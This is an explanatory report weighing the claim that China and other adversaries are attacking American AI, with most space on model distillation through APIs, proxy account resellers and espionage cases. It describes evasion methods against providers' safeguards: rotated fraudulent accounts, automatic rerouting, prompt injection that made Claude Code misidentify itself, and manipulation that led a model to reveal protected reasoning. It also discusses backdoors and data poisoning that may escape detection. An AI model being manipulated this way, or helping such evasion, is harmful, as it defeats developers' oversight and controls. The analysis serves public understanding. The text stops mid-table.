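# Are foreign adversaries already attacking America's AI systems? The claim and the evidence for it

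## What the claim says and what would count as an attack

American officials, AI companies and commentators say that foreign adversaries, above all China, are already attacking the country's AI systems. The claim covers Chinese companies that copy American models by querying them in bulk, spies who court or bribe laboratory staff, saboteurs who might plant false material in a model's training data, and hackers who target the computers that models run on. The evidence for these acts varies widely, and so does the sense in which each is an attack.

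In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, said in a statement to the news site Axios that foreign intelligence threats to AI laboratories "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had written to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time, and to distil a model is to train another one on its outputs. Commentators use stronger words. *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026) identifies the fronts as sabotage, theft and espionage.

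Targeting, campaigns and war are different things. An intelligence service targets a laboratory as soon as it lists engineers to approach, even if none of them answers. A campaign is repeated action by anyone, but in a war the adversary must be a state.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system consists of a model, its training data, its software, the computers that serve it, the tools connected to it and the people who run it. An attacker could target any of these to take, change or stop something.

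| Part | Take | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | A copy, which the thief can run without paying for the training | The numbers, so that the model errs or carries a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) | The owner's use of the files, by deleting them or locking them for ransom |
| Training data | Private or costly collections | The lessons the model learns, by planting material in the data (data poisoning) | A training run, if the developer has to throw out suspect data |
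| Training software | Code and methods that a rival would otherwise have to work out | The code, so that every model trained with it inherits a flaw | A run in progress |
| API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model | Answers in bulk, as training material for another model | The model's conduct in one session, through requests that get round its safeguards | Service to customers, by flooding it with requests |
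| Connected agents, models that can read mail or operate other programs | Documents and passwords within the agent's reach | The agent's actions, through instructions hidden in a page or message it reads (prompt injection) | The work the agent does |
| Data centres | Weights or customers' data held on the machines | Calculations, through doctored hardware | Power, cooling or network links |
| Staff | Knowledge, papers and login details | Code or decisions, through a bribed or coerced insider | Research, by scaring or luring away the people who do it |

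Weights cause the most worry because a single set of files contains the result of the whole investment. Heiding and Inglis list five ways they could get out in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted as QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026): badly configured cloud storage, an insider, a compromised supplier, systematic questioning through the API, and side channels, which are by-products of computing, such as timing or power use, that reveal what a chip is processing. The API differs from the rest of the list because it is meant for outsiders to use, so someone can copy a model through it without breaking into anything. The copier uses a customer account, which may be under a false name.

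Taking, changing and stopping correspond to the three properties that security specialists try to protect. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to read something can read it. Integrity means that it stays as its owner made it and behaves accordingly, and availability means that it works when needed. *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these properties to machine learning, where an attacker can make a system err, leak or stop. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) similarly defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

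Kratsios's accusation concerns confidentiality, since copying a model neither alters it nor takes it out of service. Tampering is a newer fear. According to The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, security agencies used to worry that an adversary would steal their data, and now they must also worry that an adversary will manipulate how machines read it. A tampered model may still work normally in most circumstances, which makes the change very hard to notice.

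### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

Much of what circulates as evidence for the claim concerns something other than attacks on AI systems. Eastman's first example is an influence operation, probably linked to China, that OpenAI broke up in June 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts made to look like grassroots American opposition to data centres. The AI system was their tool, and their target was public opinion. If the posts had worked, fewer data centres might exist, but the operators would not have compromised any model, data set or server.

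Heiding and Inglis open in the same way, with Chinese operators who used Anthropic's models against about 30 companies, agencies and institutions in 2025. The victims were those organisations, although anyone who wants a model's help with a break-in may first have to trick it past its safeguards, which is a small attack on the model itself. Even so, a long list of such episodes would be evidence that adversaries find American AI useful, but only weak evidence that they are stealing or sabotaging it.

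The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, listed five threats in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its 2021 final report: propaganda made with AI, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyber attacks, engineered biology and "adversarial AI". AI is the target only in the last category, which covers "manipulating, evading, poisoning, stealing, and biasing AI systems".

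### Espionage and attack

Computer scientists use "attack" for any technique that gets a system to do what its owner meant to prevent. They have long used the term "extraction attack" for reverse-engineering a model from the outside, and an article on CSET's website lists this among the techniques that most concern national security agencies. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an AI attack more narrowly, as purposeful manipulation intended to make the system malfunction. Stealing a model's weights would not count as an attack under that definition.

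Soldiers and international lawyers define an attack by its effects. American military doctrine separates exploitation of a network (getting in and collecting information) from attack (degrading, disrupting or destroying something). The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reserves "cyber attack" in wartime for operations that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. The manual does not treat peacetime spying as unlawful in itself, although the method used might be.

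Criminal law does punish spying, through charges such as economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material, of both. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, cited the case as a warning in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony given to the House Intelligence Committee in 2026. Feith used the language of spying, calling the leading laboratories "prime targets for foreign intelligence services".

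One practical argument for using the word "attack" more broadly is that an intruder with enough access to copy a model's weights may also have enough to alter them, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder wants until it happens. In Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, Anne Neuberger uses the language of both espionage and war within a few lines. She calls Salt Typhoon, a Chinese penetration of American telephone networks, an "intelligence success" and describes the American homeland as "always in the fight". Heiding and Inglis want the government to declare large-scale theft of AI intellectual property "a strategic attack", to be met with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, the disruption of the adversary's own infrastructure.

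That proposal is also the best reason to be careful with the label "attack", because it makes so much depend on it. American agencies break into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and a rule that defined every such intrusion as an attack would also apply to theirs.

Copying through an API is even further from the military sense of "attack". Yusuf Mahmood spoke of "distillation attacks" in his April 2026 testimony to Congress, but the wrong he described was the use of fraudulent accounts in breach of the companies' terms of service. Kratsios wrote "campaigns" in his memo, and Lawfare paraphrased this as "distillation attacks". The trade journalist Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, kept the word but put it in inverted commas. We can avoid a lot of argument by first identifying the act as copying, theft, tampering or disruption,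 and then asking whether it should be called an attack.

### Five claims in one

The sentence "foreign adversaries are already attacking American AI" contains five claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the rest:

- a foreign party is acting;
- a government directs it;
- AI is the target, and not merely present;
- the act has succeeded;
- it is going on now.

The claim that writers most often add without noticing is that a government directed the act. A government may instead have known about the act and not intervened. In September 2026, a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) said six Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered the copying. Yet the headline of Kelley's (2026) news report, *China is trying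 to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, presents the country itself as the thief. Similarly, in April, Kratsios's memo described the copiers as foreign entities "principally based in China", but the opening sentence of the Axios story called them "China-backed".

Whether AI is the target of an intrusion depends on what the intruder was after. A criminal who uses a guessed password to steal an AI company's payroll records has attacked the company but not its AI systems.

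NSA's statement that adversaries are "using and testing tools" against AI systems does not establish that any attack has succeeded, since tools being tested may fail. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). That criticism of American defences could be fair whether or not any particular laboratory had lost anything.

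The claim that adversaries are "already" attacking needs to specify when. Ding's 2026 conviction is strong proof of a theft that was over by the time prosecutors indicted the engineer in 2024, but it doesn't show that any theft is in progress.

### From exposure to harm

Evidence about a single act can also reach different depths. Five steps are enough to grade it:

1. Exposure: a weakness exists that somebody could use.
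2. Attempt: somebody has tried to use it.
3. Access: the attempt has worked, and the intruder can read, alter or halt something.
4. Loss: a copy has left, a file or model has changed, or a service has stopped.
5. Harm: the loss has had consequences, such as a stronger rival, a failed mission, an injury or a large bill.

Three discoveries from 2025 that Heiding and Inglis describe in the QOSHE text belong on the first step. The security company Wiz found a flaw through which an outsider could have run malicious programs on an Nvidia server and perhaps stolen model weights. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed they could distort calculations on Nvidia's AI chips. The security firm Horizon3.ai used flaws in open-source software to run its own code on systems that host models. Heiding and Inglis add that there is no evidence that anyone exploited these weaknesses before the researchers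 found them.

The public warnings of 2019 to 2021 rested largely on demonstrations of the same kind. The Belfer Center's main example was that a prankster or a terrorist could use a few pieces of tape to make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light. This showed a real weakness in image recognition, but not that a foreign state had ever exploited it. CSET warned that attack code had already spread widely and that defenders seemed to be losing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "The threat is not hypothetical" because firms and researchers had documented attacks on commercial systems, though the passage names no foreign state as the attacker. In the same chapter, the commission said its five threats "already have been, or soon will be" used against the United States, without separating those already used from those it expected.

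Public databases distinguish some of these steps, using their own definitions. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates catalogues of vulnerabilities from catalogues of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer archive, counts an alleged harm or near-harm as an "incident" and a merely possible one as an "issue". A related taxonomy from CSET recognises an AI harm only where there is a victim, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link to that system's behaviour. Theft of a model's weights would fail the last condition because the harm doesn't come from the model's behaviour, so a count of AI harms could miss the most serious thefts. Counting news reports would instead overstate the number of incidents, since by March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or roughly four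 for each.

An invented case shows how a finding moves up the scale as people repeat it. A security firm reviews the records of a small AI laboratory in Denver. It finds that a file server went three weeks without a software fix, and that somebody using rented machines in Hong Kong tried 400 passwords on it and got in with a contractor's. The contractor's account could open a folder of test results but not the folder with the model weights, and outgoing traffic that night was normal. The firm reports all this correctly under the title "Foreign-linked access to an AI developer". A newspaper then writes that Chinese hackers have breached an AI laboratory. A week later, a witness at a hearing cites the newspaper as proof that China has the laboratory's model, and a think tank adds the case to a table of thefts.

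This story could have developed without anyone lying. The firm established that someone had gained access. The newspaper inferred a nationality from the location of the machines used, which is poor attribution (the judgement of who carried out an act and on whose behalf) because anyone can rent those machines. The witness described the access as loss of the weights. To support the witness, the firm would have needed to find either a record of files the size of the weights leaving the server or the same model on somebody else's computers.

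## Three answers and the case for each

People who look at this record give three answers. Officials, AI companies and some commentators say yes, the attack is under way. Sceptics say the record shows commercial copying, familiar espionage and crime, and that calling these attacks on AI is misleading. Agnostics say the record cannot settle the question because the most serious attacks could leave no public evidence. The camps overlap, and some of the best support for the agnostic view comes from writers who answer yes.

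### Yes, the attack is under way

Several parties have argued parts of this case separately. They include the NSA, CISA and the FBI; Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models; Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, and Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director; and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. Adversaries, above all China, want American AI and have a long record of stealing comparable technology.
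2. American laboratories cannot yet keep out a capable state.
3. Chinese companies are already taking capabilities from American models, by deception and on a huge scale.
4. China can turn what they take against the United States.
5. So an attack is under way, and copying is unlikely to be the whole of it.

The history comes from Heiding and Inglis's essay on QOSHE. In 2004 Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from Nortel Networks, then Canada's largest technology company. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and the Chinese firm Huawei filled the gap. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, stole control software from American Superconductor and later sold turbines containing that software back to the United States. Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024.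 Heiding and Inglis stress that the United States failed to protect its assets in every case. That means less than it seems to, because a list of severe thefts leaves out the attempts that failed, but the list is still good evidence of motive and habit.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report in which Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, judged both companies' security to be well below what they would need against China. Her judgement is evidence that the companies are vulnerable, but not that they have been attacked.

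Most of the argument comes from the September advisory on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, but object to how the six Chinese companies used it. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many providers so that none would see the pattern, switched routes automatically when they were blocked, and checked the answers for signs of countermeasures. Companies that take this much trouble to hide know that the models' owners would object. MiniMax, one of the six, also used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, which makes it hard to dismiss as a side project by a few engineers.

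Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that the harm is partly military. A developer trains a frontier model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A rival who trains another model on the frontier model's useful answers can copy its skills without the refusals, and can pass the result to an army or a surveillance agency. If the rival publishes the weights, no one can withdraw them. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, makes the same argument and cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training. Anthropic adds that copying undermines export controls. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese laboratories, but a laboratory that can train on American models' answers has another way to catch up.

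ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* starts instead from how an adversary chooses targets. An attacker with limited resources looks for targets where the damage would be greatest, the defences weakest and the risk of escalation lowest. AI is attractive by these standards because a handful of companies build the models that many services depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to the services built on it. ARI gives two cases to show that AI is "already a target". In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian state media described the target as "the enemy's technological infrastructure". In the other case, Shenzhen University, which ARI calls state-linked, got access to advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud.

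Iran undoubtedly carried out the strike and meant to do damage. But cloud data centres serve many kinds of customers, so it's harder to say that Iran was targeting AI. The university used American-owned AI hardware but didn't attack anything.

Commentators go further than the agencies. Eastman describes a war with three fronts, and Pavlich (2025), in *China Just Escalated Its AI War Against America*, says China is "weaponizing AI" against civilians. Pavlich, a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, relies mainly on the 2025 break-ins in which Chinese operators used Anthropic's models, so AI was mostly the means of attack rather than the target. Pavlich says the goal was to cripple essential systems, but the passage quoted from Anthropic describes an espionage campaign that succeeded in a small number of cases.

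The agencies' version is much stronger because it names companies, models and methods, but its last step is weaker. Chinese companies' copying of models through an API shows that they want American capabilities. The further conclusion that weights have been stolen or training data sabotaged relies on motive and opportunity.

### No, this is copying, espionage and crime

Sceptics accept much of the factual account of copying, but they disagree with the agencies about how to describe it, how much difference it makes, and whether it counts as an attack.

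Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, has helped the research institute Ai2 build open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term". Lambert agrees that some Chinese laboratories are hacking APIs or jailbreaking them (tricking a model past its restrictions) and wants the companies to stop them. But Lambert objects to the jailbreaking, not to distillation itself, and would call it "jailbreaking or abuse". If "distillation" comes to mean theft, lawmakers may end up restricting a technique that nearly every AI developer uses.

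There is good evidence that distilling other companies' models is common practice. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, then answered "Partly". Lambert reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and that Ai2's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

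It can also be hard to say whether one model was distilled from another. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write a first batch of training examples, then trains a small model on them only to turn PDF files into clean text. The developer runs the small model over many documents and trains a third model from scratch on the output. Lawmakers who wanted to ban distillation would have to decide whether the third model was distilled from GPT, and Lambert's point is that the answer isn't obvious.

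None of this excuses false accounts. Unlike a company that publishes its model's weights, a company that sells access under terms forbidding rivals to train on the answers has not invited others to build on its model. Lambert also has something to lose from a crackdown, since small developers of open models depend on the technique.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the legal version of the argument by going through the kinds of property a copier might have stolen. Copyright could protect a model's software, but the copier never sees the software, and text written by a machine has no human author to own it. Patents don't fit either, because collecting answers does not by itself use a patented method. A trade secret has to be secret, but a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. That leaves only a breach of the terms of service,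 and Sokhansanj argues that if every such breach counted as theft, the word would have no limit.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against breaking into computers, comes closer to covering the copying. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), using a system for a purpose the owner forbids generally doesn't violate the Act if the user is allowed to enter the system. But if a company cuts a user off and the user comes back under a false name through a proxy service, a reseller that hides the user's identity, Sokhansanj concedes that this could violate the Act and could even be a crime. On this view the copying is not theft, but some of it may be a form of hacking under American law.

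The trade-secret argument depends on the claim that distillers took only what any customer could get, which may no longer be true. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain information such as a model's full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, the agencies' advisory listed extracting "chain-of-thought" reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) among the Chinese companies' techniques. If the developer had deliberately hidden that reasoning, the companies took more than any customer could get.

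Other sceptics argue that copying matters less than Washington thinks. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), one American official said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, although Anthropic counted far fewer requests to Claude from DeepSeek than from two of its Chinese rivals. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explains that the number of requests is a crude measure because researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers unexpectedly makes the weaker one worse, so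 a laboratory needs skill to benefit from what it collects.

Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, takes a similar view in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. He argues that not every Chinese laboratory needs distillation, and that blocking it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups and milder for large companies with their own data. Xu has also suggested that letting some distillation continue might suit the United States, because laboratories that rely on it never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Some Chinese researchers worry about the same dependence. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1, then cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

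These arguments are about harm, and they don't settle whether anyone did wrong, since a theft is still a theft even if the thief gets little use out of what he took. But much of the urgency of the claim that America is under attack comes from the supposed damage, so it matters if the damage is small.

Security researchers raise a different doubt. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, find an extensive academic literature on attacking AI but relatively few documented incidents outside the laboratory. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files), stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, because these cost less and work more reliably than a sophisticated attack on the model itself. If so, most attacks on AI companies are the same kinds that banks and hospitals face.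 The finding draws on work by Apruzzese and colleagues from 2023 and Grosse and colleagues from 2024, before companies had given AI agents much access to mail, files and passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues also say that attackers increasingly target agents, including through prompt injection. So the finding is good evidence about the past few years but weaker evidence about 2026.

### The Chinese government's reply

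The Chinese government denies the charge. On 9 September 2026, after the American advisory, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American ones, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It concludes that Washington is applying a double standard to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

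The same day, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning asked the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. She also said she had not read the reports in question, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Her remarks therefore state policy rather than rebut the evidence.

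The ministry is right that distillation is normal, and the American agencies say so too. But its remarks, as Xinhua reported them, do not address the allegation that Chinese companies disguised who they were. In private, Chinese officials have conceded slightly more. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

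### Who gains from the charge

American AI companies stand to profit if the public sees copying as an attack. If lawmakers treated it as theft, the companies would gain something close to ownership of their models' answers, which Sokhansanj argues they do not have now. If lawmakers also restricted Chinese open models, the companies would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Lambert warns of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, and expects academics and small American firms to suffer more than China would. Sokhansanj adds that the big laboratories built their own models on open-source software, published research and other people's writing. It would be odd to allow that and then forbid others to learn from the laboratories' models.

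The companies reply that their objection is narrower than this and predates the current dispute. In a passage quoted by Lambert, Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects to competitors who take capabilities illicitly. It also says it has consistently supported export controls to preserve America's lead, and that copying defeats those controls.

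This is only moderately persuasive evidence of good faith. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so a long record of supporting them fits a commercial motive as well as a patriotic one. The advisory is a better defence for the companies, because the NSA, CISA and the FBI don't sell AI models. The companies' commercial interests also have no bearing on whether a customer used a false name.

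Commercial interest probably affects which incidents become public. A company that reports copying by a Chinese rival looks like a victim with a product worth stealing, while one that reports that an intruder reached its model weights looks careless. Heiding and Inglis write that firms often keep breaches secret for fear of criminal investigations and regulatory penalties. If AI laboratories do the same, copying makes up a larger share of public incidents than of all incidents.

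### The public record cannot settle it

Agnostics build on that last point. They worry most about the theft of a frontier model's weights and the planting of a backdoor. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, and a government that receives the copy has strong reasons to keep quiet. The victim of such a theft, or of a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, may never notice, and a victim who does may tell only the FBI. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether these attacks have happened, because it could see the same evidence either way.

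Few people defend this position on its own, but its premises appear in work with other aims. ARI, which answers yes, notes that generative models do not give the same output every time, which makes it hard to tell from a model's behaviour that somebody has degraded it. It adds that manipulation "may go undetected" as long as the outputs seem to work. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker who corrupts an agent a little at a time may go unnoticed for longer than that. A company that keeps its logs only for the minimum period could discover the compromise and be unable to reconstruct how it began.

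The argument is only about what the public can see. A laboratory has its own records, and the NSA may have intercepted conversations in Beijing about what Chinese spies have obtained. It is therefore much safer to claim that outsiders can't tell than that nobody can. Officials who answer yes may or may not know something they cannot publish, and the public has no good way to check.

Critics can reply that this makes the claim of an attack unfalsifiable. If a reported theft shows that China is attacking, and the absence of reports shows that China is attacking skilfully, then no observation could count against the claim, even if no foreigner had ever attacked an American model. The same reasoning could be used to accuse any country, including an ally such as Norway. Sokhansanj does not make this objection, but has a related worry about policy errors "driven by perceived threats that outpaced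 the evidence".

The objection is sound against anyone who cites the lack of reported thefts as evidence that attacks are happening. It is weaker against the agnostics, who claim only that the lack of reports favours neither side. They can add that a sceptic who treats it as evidence that no attacks are happening is making the same mistake.

But agnostics still need to defend their position, because secret thefts do get discovered. The hackers at Nortel and the software thieves at American Superconductor presumably hoped for secrecy too, and both cases are now in textbooks. Stolen weights are of little use unless somebody runs them, and then a defector or prosecutor could expose the theft, or someone could notice that a model resembles the stolen one. Someone who says "China has the weights of a leading American model, and we will have proof of it by the end of 2028" has made a claim that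 can be shown to be wrong. Without a commitment like that, it is hard to see what would ever persuade the speaker that the theft had not happened.

### Where the answers part

The three camps disagree on four points.

| Point in dispute | Yes | No | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does copying through an API count as an attack? | Yes, when the copier uses deceit on a large scale | No: the deceit is fraud or abuse, and distillation is normal | Perhaps, but it is not the gravest danger |
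| Is a state behind it? | Beijing probably knows, and benefits | Companies have commercial reasons of their own | Secret orders would not be in the public record |
| Has anything beyond copying succeeded? | Yes, and worse than the known cases is likely | Yes, but by familiar espionage and crime | Possibly, without the public knowing |
| What does silence show? | That victims and attackers keep quiet | That little has happened | Very little by itself |

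The dispute about copying is partly about how to define an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues use a definition from an international security standard, which includes any attempt to steal an asset or "make unauthorized use" of it. Chinese companies that queried Claude through false accounts would easily meet that definition. But so would someone who borrows a friend's password, so meeting it is weak evidence that an act is serious.

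State involvement is more a question of fact. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne reports that the government documents encourage distillation without instructing anyone to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports the technique. This is consistent with a government that wants the results and does not ask how companies get them. It doesn't rule out a secret order, which would be unlikely to appear in a policy package.

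Adversaries have done more than copy AI systems, since a jury convicted Leon Ding of stealing Google's AI secrets. Sceptics can rightly say that the method was old-fashioned insider theft. There has also been tampering. According to ARI, in July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attacker came close to doing real harm, as only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running, but ARI does not connect the attack to any foreign government.

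The silence should already reassure anyone who thinks the theft of a frontier model would leak within months. But someone who expects such a theft to stay hidden for ten years can learn almost nothing from the silence, because frontier models worth stealing have not existed for that long.

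## Copying American models through their public interfaces

Copying American models through their APIs is the best-documented part of the claim that adversaries are attacking American AI. Anthropic has counted the requests it blames on Chinese companies, OpenAI and Google have described campaigns against their own models, and three federal agencies have named culprits. People disagree about how much to trust the details, what to call the copying and how much the copiers gained.

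### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose a laboratory wants its student to get better at repairing software. It collects 50,000 faulty programs and asks the teacher to fix each one. It runs the repaired programs and throws out those that still fail. Then it shows the student each remaining faulty program and adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning. If it works, the student also gets better at repairing programs that were not in the collection.

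The laboratory never gets access to the teacher model's weights, so it can only produce a model that imitates the teacher in the areas it asked about.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says a developer can also use the stronger teacher model to clean errors out of training data or to grade the student's work. Grading is important in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether the student has correctly translated a large body of code into another programming language. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude as a grader.

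A model's reasoning trace, the written-out reasoning behind its answer, is the most useful output to copy. A student model trained on these traces can learn to imitate the teacher model's method, such as how to split up a problem or test a guess, while one trained only on final answers has to work out the method itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* points out that reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop. Copying it therefore saves a lot of money. For this reason, many American developers hide the full traces, and some show customers only a summary.

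Chinese laboratories have sometimes got models to reveal their hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which techniques worked. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found people extracting reasoning it had encrypted. They manipulated the model into reproducing the protected text in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI has fixed the bug that allowed this, and says other companies' models have the same weakness.

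### Proxy services, false accounts and bought transcripts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese customers buy it from proxy services, which they call transfer stations. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that these customers can usually get it for a tenth of the official price, even though Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026.

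The operator of a transfer station collects accounts, and software passes each customer's request to the model through whichever account is free. Anthropic sees the account, and perhaps an address in Singapore, but not the customer. If it closes the account, the operator switches to another. CNAS found a mature trade, with free Chinese software to manage the passwords and billing, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The biggest reseller of access to Claude has made more than 50,000 sales. One large operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. Anthropic has described a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

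The prices are low partly because operators cheat. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that operators use stolen credentials, secretly substitute other models, and sell customers' conversations as training data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a test by CISPA, a German research centre, of a proxy advertised as offering Google's Gemini 2.5. The proxy answered 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 answered almost 84 percent correctly through Google's own API.

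A laboratory that distilled through such a proxy could spend weeks training on the wrong model's answers. It would therefore want to check the quality of the answers even if no American company had tried to spoil them. The NSA, CISA and FBI treat such checks as a way to detect countermeasures. The checks may serve that purpose, but a careful buyer would also run them because fakes are common in this market.

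Legitimate businesses can also conceal copying. OpenRouter, an American service, lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection, and CNAS notes that a Chinese laboratory's requests would look like any other OpenRouter traffic. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud and promises customers that it won't share their requests with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see only part of a copying campaign.

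A laboratory can also copy a model without querying it, by buying conversations that other people have had with it. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from users of third-party applications. Martindale (2026) observes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is harder to stop than direct querying. The original users were asking for help with their own work, so their requests would not look like extraction.

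Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company to harvest conversations. Its evidence is that the service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's own. That is suspicious, but MiniMax may simply have wanted to profit from Chinese programmers' demand for American models, which are better at coding. It could also have had both motives.

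Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days and kept at least some of the conversations for training. One customer, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic believes this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a police system. It's hard to believe that a government directing these campaigns would have wanted its police and military data sent to an American company.

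### What the companies have counted

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer). MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

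The September report covers seven companies and much larger numbers. It gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
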